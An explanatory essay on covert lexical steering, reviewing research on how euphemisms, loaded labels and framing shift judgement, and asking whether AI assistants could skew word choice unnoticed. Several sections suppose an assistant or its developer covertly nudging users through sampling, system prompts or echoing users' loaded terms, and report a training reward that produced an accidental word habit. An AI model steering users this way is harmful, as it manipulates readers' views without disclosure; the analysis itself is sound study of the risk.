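# Covert Word-Choice Steering by AI Assistants and Whether Users Can Detect It

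## What lexical steering is and what makes it covert

Lexical steering means shifting what readers believe or feel by choosing among words for the same thing, without changing the stated facts. Politicians and headline writers have long done this, and readers expect it of them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now write and summarise for a very large public, and they also have to choose between words in every sentence. Their choices may consistently favour one side, and readers may or may not be able to tell.

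Suppose two people ask an assistant what happened at a council meeting in the invented town of Ashby, and get these answers:

> On Monday the council voted 5 to 4 for a plan to trim library hours from 50 a week to 35. The mayor, who has been firm about the budget since spring, said the change would save $200,000 a year.

> On Monday the council voted 5 to 4 for a scheme to slash library hours from 50 a week to 35. The mayor, who has been stubborn about the budget since spring, claimed the change would save $200,000 a year.

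The vote, the hours and the sum are the same in both versions. Four words differ, and all four make the council look worse in the second. The difference is mostly in connotation, the attitude a word conveys beyond its literal meaning. Bertrand Russell joked about this on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool."

Here "trim" is a euphemism, the softer word, and "slash" is a dysphemism, the harsher word for the same thing. *X-phemism and creativity* (Allan, 2012) uses a third term, orthophemism, for the plain expression, such as "die" rather than "pass away" or "croak". Most euphemism is harmless, as when an assistant writes "passed away" to a widow. Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*, lists six purposes it serves, including sparing people offence, binding a group together and being funny. Only the kind Burridge calls underhand is meant to mislead,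 such as the medical jargon "negative patient care outcome" for a death.

A word's connotations also depend on the setting and the hearer, which is why Burridge remarks that there is never an "Everyman's euphemism". "Scheme", for example, sounds shifty to an American but is an ordinary name for a public programme in Britain.

One harsh word therefore proves little. Skew is a more useful concept. It is a systematic difference, against a stated baseline, in how often a source uses one word rather than an alternative. The baseline is the body of text or the model used for comparison. If an assistant writes "slash" in 60 of 100 stories about cuts by one party's councils, and in 40 of 100 about equally deep cuts by the other party's, it has a skew. Slant is broader than skew because it is the lean of a whole text towards one side, whether that comes from words, arguments or the selection of facts.

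### Lies, omissions, arguments and agreement

If the real saving in Ashby were $50,000, both versions would contain a falsehood that a fact-checker could correct, but nobody could correct "slash" in the same way. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the narrative*, found that people judged both soft and harsh descriptions of an act to be largely truthful and distinct from lies, even though the choice between them changed how favourably people rated the act. A speaker who steers through word choice therefore avoids much of the damage to reputation that a liar risks.

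Leaving out facts is a different technique from lexical steering, and researchers on news bias distinguish the two. *In Plain Sight* (2019) separates lexical bias, which comes from the journalist's wording, from informational bias, which comes from the choice of what to report or quote. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) gives an example of each from the same collection of articles. The lexical example says that Donald Trump "is investing more in conspiracy theories." The informational one reports that an Arizona group spent much of a day scurrying to arrange travel after an unexpected call from Trump. Its wording is mild, but the detail makes Trump look inconsiderate.

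*In Plain Sight* found that the large majority of the biased passages it recorded were informational, and almost half of those (48.7%) were inside quotations. By that count, wording accounts for the smaller part of slant in the news. The count may understate wording's share because annotators can mark only what they notice, and it doesn't measure how much each passage influences readers.

Lexical steering also differs from arguing a case. An assistant that told its user the council should have raised parking fees instead would be offering a reason the user could weigh and reject, whereas the word "scheme" offers no reason. Most experiments on persuasion by AI assistants have used text that argues for a side, so their results may not hold for single words.

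When an assistant agrees with the user, the influence runs the other way, and the user's vocabulary steers the model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put political questions to language models in wording favoured by one side or the other, and the models' answers moved towards the position the wording signalled. Among open-weight models, the average shift was 0.88 points on the study's scale, compared with 1.22 when the question contained a politically loaded premise. Both kinds of influence can combine if an assistant adopts a user's loaded term and repeats it as though it were the standard name.

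### Where the line blurs

The definition requires two words for the same thing, but competing political terms often differ in meaning. "Amnesty" and "path to citizenship" are rival names for American proposals about immigrants without legal status. An amnesty forgives an offence, while a path to citizenship is a procedure that may include fines and years of waiting, and a law could provide either without the other. *Framing the Narrative* acknowledges that the contested expressions in its own material can carry different characterisations or presuppositions, so its results show sensitivity to loaded wording and do not isolate the effect of pure synonyms.

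Even the textbook pair, "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", differs in meaning as well as tone. Torture is a crime, and officials who preferred the softer phrase were denying that anyone had committed it. Walker and colleagues, who use this pair as their example, call them "semantically related", which is weaker than calling them synonyms.

A rough test is to ask whether someone who dislikes a word would still accept the sentence as true, though badly put. The mayor of Ashby would dislike "slash" but could hardly deny that the hours fell by 30%. The sponsor of an immigration bill, however, would say that "this bill grants amnesty" is false. The first case would be less clear without the printed figures, because "trim" and "slash" suggest cuts of different sizes and the reader would have only the word to judge by.

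Some subjects have no neutral word. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) mentions three labels for American schoolchildren whose first language is not English: "limited English proficient", "English learner" and "emergent bilingual". The first describes what the children lack, the second what they are doing, and the third a skill they will have. The mildest term can also be less precise. "Noncitizens" sounds gentler than "illegal immigrants", but it also covers foreign students and permanent residents who have every right to be in the country. On such subjects, skew can only be measured by comparison with another source or another case, so the baseline has to be stated.

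Researchers usually treat these questions as part of framing, which they commonly divide into two kinds. An equivalency frame changes the label but is meant to leave the thing described the same, such as calling ground beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". An issue frame, which Flusberg and colleagues call an emphasis frame, changes which aspect of an issue the writer emphasizes, and so changes the information too. For example, a writer can present a dispute over a rally as a matter of free speech or of public order. Pure lexical steering is close to equivalency framing, while "amnesty" leans towards issue framing.

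Flusberg and colleagues find the division too coarse and add a category, lexical framing, for labels with different connotations. For example, they contrast meat from a "factory farm" with meat from a "humane family farm". But those phrases surely describe two different farms, which suggests that adding a category does not remove the difficulty.

In the same review, Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects don't show people to be irrational. Many researchers have concluded that they do, since people respond differently to statements with the same logical content. Flusberg and colleagues reply that a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence, and that a sensible listener uses it. If a reporter who sat through the budget debate writes "slash", the reader learns something about how the cut looked to an informed observer.

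That defence works less well for an assistant. The inference is sound only if the model's choice of "slash" depended on how severe the cut was. If the choice came from a habit left over from training, the reader is treating the word as testimony about Ashby when it has no bearing on Ashby.

### What exactly is hidden

Steering is covert when nobody has disclosed it to the user and the user has not noticed it, whether or not anyone intended it. Three things can go unnoticed, and a user can notice one without noticing the others.

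One covert element is the word choice, because readers see the word used but not the alternatives. A reader of the second Ashby report sees "slash" without "trim" to compare it with. Some loaded words also don't look loaded. Flusberg and colleagues point out that "cause" tends to come before words like "death" and "damage", and "produce" before words like "results" and "goods", so these near-synonyms bring different associations to mind.

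The pattern across many answers can also be hidden. A reader may notice the word "slash" in one answer and resent it, but even a careful reading of that answer won't show whether the assistant uses the word when writing about every council or only some.

The last is the effect on the reader. Someone can notice the word "stubborn", discount it, and come away thinking a little less of the mayor anyway. Disclosure would not necessarily help, because users who are told that an assistant's wording leans to one side still have to guess how far it has moved them.

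### How a model arrives at a word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Usually several continuations are reasonable, and the choice among them is close to a weighted random draw.

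Suppose a model choosing the verb in the Ashby story gives "slash" and "trim" a probability of 0.50 each, and a change in training raises "slash" to 0.53. Either word can appear before or after the change, so a reader can't detect it from a single story. A person who reads twenty such stories should expect "slash" 10.6 times instead of 10. Over a million stories, the change adds about 30,000 uses of the word, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 500. Anyone who had all the stories and counted the word would therefore see the shift clearly, even though no individual reader could.

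Google has run something like this in public. SynthID-Text, its watermark for machine-written text, works at the sampling step. According to Nature Asia, it subtly biases the model's word choice in a way that matching software can later recognise. Google DeepMind tested it on about 20 million answers from the Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no sign that the watermark made the answers worse.

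So a company can alter word choice across millions of conversations without users rating the answers lower. The parallel with steering is limited, though, because the watermark identifies text without favouring any side of a question. Users who give a thumbs-up are also only recording that they were satisfied with an answer, and they may still have noticed something odd about it.

The watermark is also a deliberate skew. A company that wanted a political skew could create one more simply with the system prompt, the instructions it gives a model before the user's message, which the user usually does not see. These instructions are part of the text the model is continuing, so they change the probability of every word that follows. A line asking for "measured language about the council" would make "trim" more likely in every story without mentioning the word.

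Skews also arise by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

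The system prompt behind that personality called for "playful use of language", and the part OpenAI published names no creature. The company traced the habit mainly to a reward in training that happened to favour creature metaphors. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. For a later model, which was already in training before the company found the cause, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool Codex, deliberately steering word choice to offset an accidental habit.

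The goblin references were skew but not steering, because they didn't persuade users of anything. The episode does show how long a developer can miss a pattern in its own product. OpenAI first clearly saw this one in November 2025, says it may have begun earlier, and at the time did not find the numbers especially alarming. The investigation started because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and "goblin" was added to the list of words to check because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of it. The word is conspicuous in an answer about software. Users would have far less to complain about if a model drifted from "trim" to "slash", and a developer that never compared the counts of those two words would not know about the change.

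## How one changed word alters a reader's judgement

Changing "trim" to "slash" matters only if it makes readers think worse of the council. Psychologists have tested such swaps since at least the 1970s, and most of the experiments below find a shift in judgement, though often a small one. The cause is less certain. A word may change how readers feel about the thing it names, lead them to infer details that the text left out, or reveal what the writer thinks. Flusberg and colleagues treat these as processes that can operate together, even in one reader. But they lead to different predictions about which readers a word will influence, and when.

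### Feelings that come with a word

The word "slash" brings knives to mind. For a short while after reading a word, people find it easier to think of related ideas, an effect psychologists call priming. People who have just read "table" recognise "chair" faster than usual, but not "suitcase". If the related ideas are unpleasant, readers may associate some of that unpleasantness with the council.

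The clearest evidence comes from words with nearly the same meaning. In an experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people read that a man called Daniel was either "totally" or "utterly" changed when he came home. Those who read "utterly" rated him as colder and less competent. Neither word indicates whether he changed for the better, but "utterly" tends to come before words for bad things. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?* mentions a less subtle case, in which people felt less empathy for cows after reading that someone had "harvested" them than after reading "slaughtered" or "killed".

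If a loaded word changed readers' judgement only through emotion, its effect would not depend on who chose it or how much the reader knew. The effect would also be weaker on people who felt less emotion at the word, and there is some support for this. In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when the description was "400 people will die". Other researchers later gave a problem of this type to native speakers of English and Korean, and the gap disappeared when people read it in a foreign language.

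One explanation for the foreign-language effect is that words learned in a classroom evoke less emotion than words learned at home. If so, an assistant's loaded English would influence people who learned English at school less. But few studies have looked for the effect outside problems about gains and losses, so applying it to words like "slash" is a guess.

Priming can't explain every framing effect. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which students read a news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The students then quickly decided whether strings of letters were real words. If the story had worked by priming, the free-speech group should have been faster to recognise "liberty" and the public-order group "danger". Neither effect appeared, but the free-speech group was more tolerant of the rally. The story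 had changed how much weight students gave to each value. This was an issue frame, in which the headline and several sentences differed between versions. A single changed adjective may well work more simply.

### Filling in what the text leaves open

Every text leaves out some details, such as the size of the Ashby cut when the figures are missing, and readers fill them in from general knowledge. The choice of word influences which general knowledge they use.

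A 1932 experiment showed that changing one word can alter how people remember a picture. People saw a rough drawing of two circles joined by a line, which could have been either eyeglasses or dumbbells, with one of those words as its label. When they later drew it from memory, their copies looked more like the object named in the label than the original had.

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For other students, they replaced "hit" with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimates ranged from just under 32 miles an hour for "contacted" to just over 40 for "smashed". In a second experiment with 150 students, Loftus and Palmer waited a week and then asked whether there had been any broken glass. The film showed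 none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

Econlib's *Framing Effects* (2005) puts this experiment alongside the half-full and half-empty glass. The comparison is loose because "half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, while cars that smash into each other are usually going faster than cars that make contact.

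Psychologists have also argued about what the verb changed. A student who was unsure of the speed may have taken the verb as a hint, even though their memory of the film was intact. McCloskey and Zaragoza argued for a similar explanation in 1985. They showed people slides of a theft that included, for example, a hammer, and then gave some of them a text that mentioned a screwdriver instead. When later asked to choose between the hammer and a wrench, the misled group picked the hammer about as often as everyone else, which suggests that the text had not erased their memory of it. The dispute hardly matters for a reader of the Ashby report, who never saw the budget debate and so has no memory of it.

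On this account, a word should affect a reader's judgement most where a text is vague, and less as the text gives more detail. Once a reader has seen "from 50 a week to 35", the word "slash" should have little effect on their judgement.

### What the choice of word gives away

A student in the accident experiment might also have supposed that the questioner knew how fast the cars were going and chose "smashed" for that reason. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's information leakage account of framing is based on inferences like this one. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they call two descriptions information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent.

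Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give the reasoning as a short application of Bayes' rule. Let C be some fact that bears on the listener's decision, and let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions. Suppose speakers are more likely to use "A" when C holds than when it does not:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows that a listener should think C more probable after hearing "A" than after hearing "B":

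P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

For Ashby, C could be the claim that the cut is severe by the standards of similar towns. Suppose a reader initially thinks C is as likely as not, and that reporters use "slash" for 80% of severe cuts and 30% of ordinary ones, and "trim" for the rest. A reader who sees "slash" should put the chance of a severe cut at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. A reader who sees "trim" should put it at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35), or 22%. The percentages are made up, but the shift would go in the same direction whenever reporters use "slash" more often for severe cuts than for ordinary ones.

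People do seem to leak information through the descriptions they choose. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported how often it had landed on black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

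Listeners pick up on this too. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full cup and one empty one, and asked them to pour water from the full cup into the empty one and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the cup that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants did not realise the wording was being tested.

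A speaker's choice of words reveals their opinion in the same way. Participants who had read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to describe it by its success rate than participants who had read about a hopeless one, although both teams succeeded equally often. In a version of the disease problem that stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 81% of participants who preferred the safe programme later described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie regard their work on the disease problem as preliminary.

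All of these experiments used neutral descriptions of proportions. Loaded words should probably reveal more about a writer's opinion, because a reporter who calls a mayor "stubborn" where "firm" would do has more or less stated an opinion of the mayor.

If word choice moves readers through information leakage, the effect should depend on what they believe about the writer, and some evidence fits this. In a study that Flusberg and colleagues cite, strong language made a message more persuasive when the source was credible and less persuasive when it was not. In another study, a news report about an alleged sexual assault called either the accuser or the accused man a victim, and readers gave more support to whichever person had that label. Only readers who identified that language as an influence on their judgement showed the effect, which suggests that they took it as a sign of whom the writer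 thought deserved support.

People form a better impression of a stranger when a list of the stranger's traits begins with a good one. This happened even when researchers told them that a computer had ordered the traits randomly, so the order didn't reflect anyone's opinion. If word choice works the same way as word order, telling users that an assistant's vocabulary is an accident of training would not stop it from affecting them.

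### Soft words for bad acts

Walker and colleagues tested loaded labels in four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about what someone had done, such as that Emily worked at a "slaughterhouse" or at a "meat processing plant". Other pairs were "torture" and "enhanced interrogation", and "killing" and "neutralizing".

The questions differed between studies, according to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021). In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they rated the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also received factual information about the event, and everyone rated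 only their agreement with the action.

The softer term made people judge the act more favourably, even though they rated both wordings as largely truthful. They also rated speakers who used either term as more moral and trustworthy than liars, though that is a low standard.

Extra detail weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. We would expect the weakening if readers use wording to fill gaps in what they know. The remaining effect is harder to explain that way and may come from emotion. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that emotion is one possible reason euphemisms work, but that the reason remains unclear.

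Differences in meaning could also explain some of the effect. A meat processing plant may only cut and pack meat, so some participants who approved of Emily's job may have pictured a different job. Because the speakers were anonymous and the events fictional, participants also had no reason to suspect a motive behind the wording or to discount it. Walker counts this as a limitation, but it makes the experiment more like reading an assistant's answer, where the reader usually doesn't know which view the word choice favors.

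*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports studies of bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. People who read about the offence under a soft label thought it less serious, and as a result were less inclined to punish the offender. When the researchers openly restated the soft label in plain terms in some conditions, participants judged more harshly, but the soft label still had some influence. This is hard to explain if soft labels work only by leaving gaps for readers to fill, since the plain term should have closed the gap. It also suggests that adding a correction may not fully undo steering.

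Companies also describe their own conduct in soft words. In *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021) tested whether this affects readers' judgement. They recruited 680 people through a French online work platform and divided them into four equal groups. Each group read six scenarios about company practices, two economic, two social and two environmental. Within each group, the practices were either all ethical or all unethical, and the wording was either all plain or all soft. The soft wording replaced "sewage sludge" with "biosolids", for example. Participants rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it.

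Soft wording made bad practices look less bad and good ones look better. Most of the euphemisms also shifted people's stated willingness to sign in the company's favour. Soft wording worked even on respondents who already saw companies as hypocritical, though Farrow and colleagues had predicted it would not.

That is a problem for the information leakage account, under which a suspicious listener should discount a flattering word. Perhaps the respondents did not recognise the flattery. Volunteers in the pretests judged the plain versions much more neutral than the soft ones, but each participant in the experiment saw only one wording. Someone who sees "biosolids" without the plain alternative may think it is the technical name.

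Farrow and colleagues tried to choose pairs of terms that overlap heavily in meaning, but they concede that euphemisms often overlap only in part with the plain terms. "Facilitating payments", one of their examples, can suggest that a company paid for a legitimate service. Some of the effect that seems to come from softer wording may instead come from readers believing what the euphemism implies.

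### The beast and the virus

Results of this kind can be fragile, as a dispute over crime metaphors shows. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The report had two versions with the same statistics, but one called crime a beast and the other called it a virus. Roughly seven in ten people who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails. Little more than half of those who read the virus version did so, and more of them wanted to reform the city's schools or economy.

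Word association alone did not produce the difference. Flusberg and colleagues describe another version in which participants listed a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The two groups' solutions did not differ. Readers apparently had to think of crime as a beast before catching and caging it seemed the natural response.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen and colleagues challenged the finding with four experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, which the original design had lacked, and removed other figures of speech from some versions. In two of the experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading the report. The metaphor made no difference, and reading about crime pushed people towards enforcement whichever version they read.

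In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since the first studies, so researchers needed new data on how people saw the policy options. They collected those data, ran two more experiments and again found an effect of the metaphor. The reply supports the original finding, but it also implies that the effect depends on current public opinion and on the options researchers offer, so the effect is unlikely to be large.

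The wider literature also shows that metaphors are, on average, only slightly more persuasive than literal language. Flusberg, Thibodeau and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the overall correlation with persuasion at 0.07 and 0.09. A third, on metaphors in politics, found an average difference of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 54 of every 100 people who read the metaphor would score above the midpoint of the group that read plain language, compared with 50 if the metaphor had no effect. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, in studies that used a single new metaphor early in a message about a familiar subject.

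"Beast" and "virus" mean different things, so the dispute bears only indirectly on steering by word choice. A more dramatic claim about wording has held up less well. On the eve of the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked some Californians how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 95.5% in the first group and 81.8% in the second. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the effect, though its defenders reply that a field experiment is hard to repeat exactly.

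### When a word matters most

Of the conditions that strengthen a word's effect, vagueness has the clearest support. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, including some of the tests with detailed descriptions, and concludes that wording can persuade more when the details of an event are lacking. Summaries leave out details, and people often ask an assistant for one because they have not read the original. A loaded verb can therefore sway readers more in a two-line summary than in a full report.

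Knowledge of the subject usually protects a reader. People who knew little about basketball valued a player more when they read that he made 60% of his free throws than when they read that he missed 40%. Fans of the sport valued him the same either way, because they already knew that 60% is poor. Experts lose this advantage when a problem comes without its usual context. Physicians, for example, judge a treatment differently depending on whether bare statistics describe survival or death. Knowledge can even increase the effect of issue frames, which present a case as a matter of, say, public order or free speech, because an informed reader sees more easily how that concern bears on the case.

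The Bayesian argument implies that readers with weak opinions should be the easiest to move. With the same made-up figures as before, the word "slash" raises an undecided reader's confidence that the Ashby cut is severe from 50% to 73%, but a reader who was already 95% sure goes only to 98%. The crime experiments had similar results. Republicans, who tend to have firmer views on crime, favoured enforcement under either metaphor, and only Democrats and independents were affected by which metaphor they read.

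Wording still affects readers who have a political allegiance. In five experiments by Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, liberals and conservatives alike responded more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation" (Ohio University, *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques*, 2019). Wording can also push these readers further in the direction they already lean. When Walker described political events to Democrats and Republicans in their own side's language, their judgements became more extreme and the two parties disagreed more.

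Those readers also found a speaker who used their side's terms more trustworthy and open-minded than one who described the same events neutrally. An assistant that adopted a user's loaded vocabulary might therefore seem fairer to that user than one that avoided it.

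## Whether contested labels move political opinion

The crime wave in Addison was invented, so people had no opinion of it before they read the report. In a real political dispute, most readers have heard both sides' vocabulary many times and may have stopped reacting to it. Yet American campaigners have argued for years over whether journalists should write "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant", because they believe the choice affects which policies the public will accept. Two studies of that choice seem to contradict each other. In one, the label made no difference to people's views on immigration policy, while in the other, support for strict policies fell where local newspapers used "illegal immigrant" less.

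### One word in a survey question

Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, surveyed 2,188 people across the country online in November 2007. They randomly varied whether respondents read "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized" before the word "immigrants", and asked how far they agreed with three policies. The first would legalise immigrants who lacked legal status. The second, based on the DREAM Act bill, would do so only for those who had finished high school, stayed out of trouble and enrolled in college or the military. The third would end automatic citizenship for babies born in the US to parents without legal status.

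Separately, the researchers varied the description of each policy. Some people read that immigrants should get "amnesty", and others that they should get "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens". In the DREAM Act question, some respondents were told that the immigrants had come to the US as young children. In the citizenship question, some read that the Constitution made these babies citizens, and others that "current law" did.

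The three labels produced almost identical average answers on every policy. People who read "illegal" were slightly less opposed to legalisation than the others, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The policy descriptions mattered more. Support for legalisation was 0.51 standard deviations higher without the word "amnesty". Mentioning that the immigrants had arrived as children raised support for the DREAM Act by about 0.26, and citing the Constitution raised support for birthright citizenship by 0.15. Merolla and colleagues advise campaigners to focus on how they frame policies instead of on what they call immigrants.

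Each of the three labels went to only about 730 people. A difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can easily go undetected in groups of that size, so the survey could have missed an effect as small as the average for political metaphors. But it rules out an effect close to that of "amnesty".

### When the Associated Press dropped the term

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose copy many American newspapers print with little or no change, told its journalists to stop calling people "illegal immigrants". The term almost vanished from its reports. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban to test whether the label affects newspaper readers.

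Djourelova studied the effect of the AP's April 2013 ban on "illegal immigrant" by comparing counties. Newspapers differ in how much AP copy they print, so the ban changed what people read in some counties much more than in others. Comparing public opinion before and after the ban would not have been enough, because other things changed too. For example, ABC, NBC and CNN had already promised to drop the term, according to The World's *AP drops illegal immigrant why it matters* (2016).

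Suppose Ashby's newspaper prints a lot of AP copy and the paper in the next county prints none. After the ban, support for more border patrols falls from 56% to 53% around Ashby and from 54% to 52% in the next county. A speech by the president or a change at CNN would reach both counties, so it could explain a two-point fall in each. The extra one-point fall around Ashby is the estimated effect of the ban, provided that opinion in the two counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

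Djourelova measured each outlet's reliance on the AP by counting the articles about immigrants that the outlet took from the agency before the ban. Outlets often print AP text without crediting it, so she also used software that flagged any article whose opening largely matched an AP report from the previous day.

At an average outlet, the share of articles mentioning immigrants that used the term "illegal immigrant" fell from about 25% before the ban to about 14% after it. Use of the term fell across outlets generally, but it fell by 7.2 percentage points more at those with above-median reliance on the AP. An earlier version of the study, Djourelova's *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), puts the relative fall at 28%. Most of the fall came from copied AP articles, and reporters at daily newspapers hardly changed their own vocabulary in response to the ban.

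Djourelova measured opinion using answers from about 192,000 people in later years of the survey series that Merolla and colleagues used. After the ban, support for more border security fell slightly further in counties that relied more on the AP. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), the extra fall was 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of reliance, or roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support also fell for letting police question suspected unauthorised immigrants, fining firms that employ them and barring them from public services. The ban had no detectable effect on how people voted.

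The people whose opinions changed were mostly self-described moderates in places with few immigrants, which fits the Bayesian argument that a word most influences people with weak opinions. In the 2020 version, the effect came from frequent newspaper readers, as expected if newspapers caused it.

Djourelova's checks make several other explanations unlikely. She found no change in views on nine other issues, including abortion, gay marriage and health care, so AP-reliant counties were probably not just turning more liberal in general. In the survey years before the ban, opinion had moved in parallel in counties with high and low reliance on AP. Apart from the banned term and its substitutes, AP-reliant outlets' language on immigration did not become more left-leaning relative to other outlets', and they did not cover the subject less. Their circulation also held steady, so readers don't seem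 to have left over the change. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that did not adjust its language until 2014, had no similar effect.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. By Djourelova's estimate, support for border security fell by 0.45 points for every one-point fall in the share of articles using the term. A ten-point fall would then change the minds of more than four in every hundred people, counting those who never read a newspaper. Her simpler analysis, which related changes in local papers' use of the term to changes in local opinion, found no connection, possibly because counting a phrase in local papers is a poor measure of what people read. The finding therefore depends entirely on the comparison between AP-reliant counties and the rest. That comparison is good, but I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

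### Large effects that change more than a word

Some political wording effects are far larger, and welfare is the classic case. In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked some respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". No more than about a quarter of the first group said that the country spent too little, compared with nearly two-thirds of the second. The phrases overlap but don't refer to quite the same spending. To many Americans, "welfare" means cash benefits and brings waste and bureaucracy to mind, while "assistance to the poor" could also cover school meals or job training.

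A recent immigration poll has the same problem in a stronger form. Morris (2026) reports in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* that, in a survey of 1,035 American adults, 45% supported an "amnesty" and 76% supported a "path to citizenship". Net support (supporters minus opponents) was minus 2 points for the first wording and plus 58 for the second. Morris calls this a 60-point swing "driven entirely by question wording".

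The full questions, however, describe different policies. The amnesty would give legal status to people who entered the country illegally, with no further conditions. The path to citizenship would be open only to undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Someone who wanted to legalise long-settled taxpayers but not recent arrivals could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Morris's figure that 51% of respondents contradicted themselves on immigration may therefore be too high. We can't tell from the poll how much of the 60 points is due to the word "amnesty".

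In 2007, Merolla and colleagues ran a cleaner test of "amnesty", comparing it with "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" in otherwise identical sentences. The two phrases still differ in meaning, because "eventually" suggests a wait that "amnesty" does not. The study's other two policy frames were not synonyms. Saying that the immigrants came as young children adds a fact that a voter may reasonably think matters.

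Describing the same policy differently can have no detectable effect on support for it. In February 2022, researchers asked 1,444 residents of Cook County, which includes Chicago, about "welcoming ordinances", local rules that stop police from helping to enforce federal immigration law. Some respondents read that the purpose was to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, some read that it was to show a commitment to inclusivity, and the rest read no reason. Support hardly differed between the groups, and the survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats and Republicans disagreed strongly about the rules, but the stated purpose had no clear effect on either party's supporters.

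That result is easy to overlook because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. A reader who knew only the welfare result and the amnesty poll would probably greatly overestimate how often wording matters.

### A loaded word can backfire

The polling firm YouGov tested the immigrant labels again between December 2023 and January 2024, on 3,000 people. *What do Americans think about immigrants?* (Rossell Hayes, 2025) reports that nearly equal shares had an unfavourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" (38%) and "undocumented immigrants" (39%). But the harsher label drew more favourable opinions, with 20% favourable towards "illegal immigrants" and 13% towards "undocumented immigrants". Among independents, the favourable shares were 21% and 6%.

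Rossell Hayes suggests two reasons. People may know "undocumented" less well and so choose the middle answer more often (48% did, compared with 42% for "illegal"). Alternatively, sympathetic respondents may object to "illegal" and answer more warmly to make up for it.

YouGov gave half the sample a list experiment to find out whether people were adjusting their answers. Respondents saw six groups and said only how many they viewed favourably. Five groups, including liberals, atheists and Evangelical Christians, were the same for everyone, and the sixth was "immigrants", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants". This hid each person's view of the sixth group, but a difference between the average counts would show which label people liked better. The averages were 2.25 with "illegal immigrants" and 2.27 with "undocumented immigrants", so the gap had disappeared.

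Rossell Hayes takes this to mean that opinions don't truly depend on which of the two labels people see. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The margin of error was about 6.5 points, so chance could account for much of the original seven-point gap. List experiments are also imprecise because people's feelings about the other five groups add noise, so this one could miss a real difference of several points.

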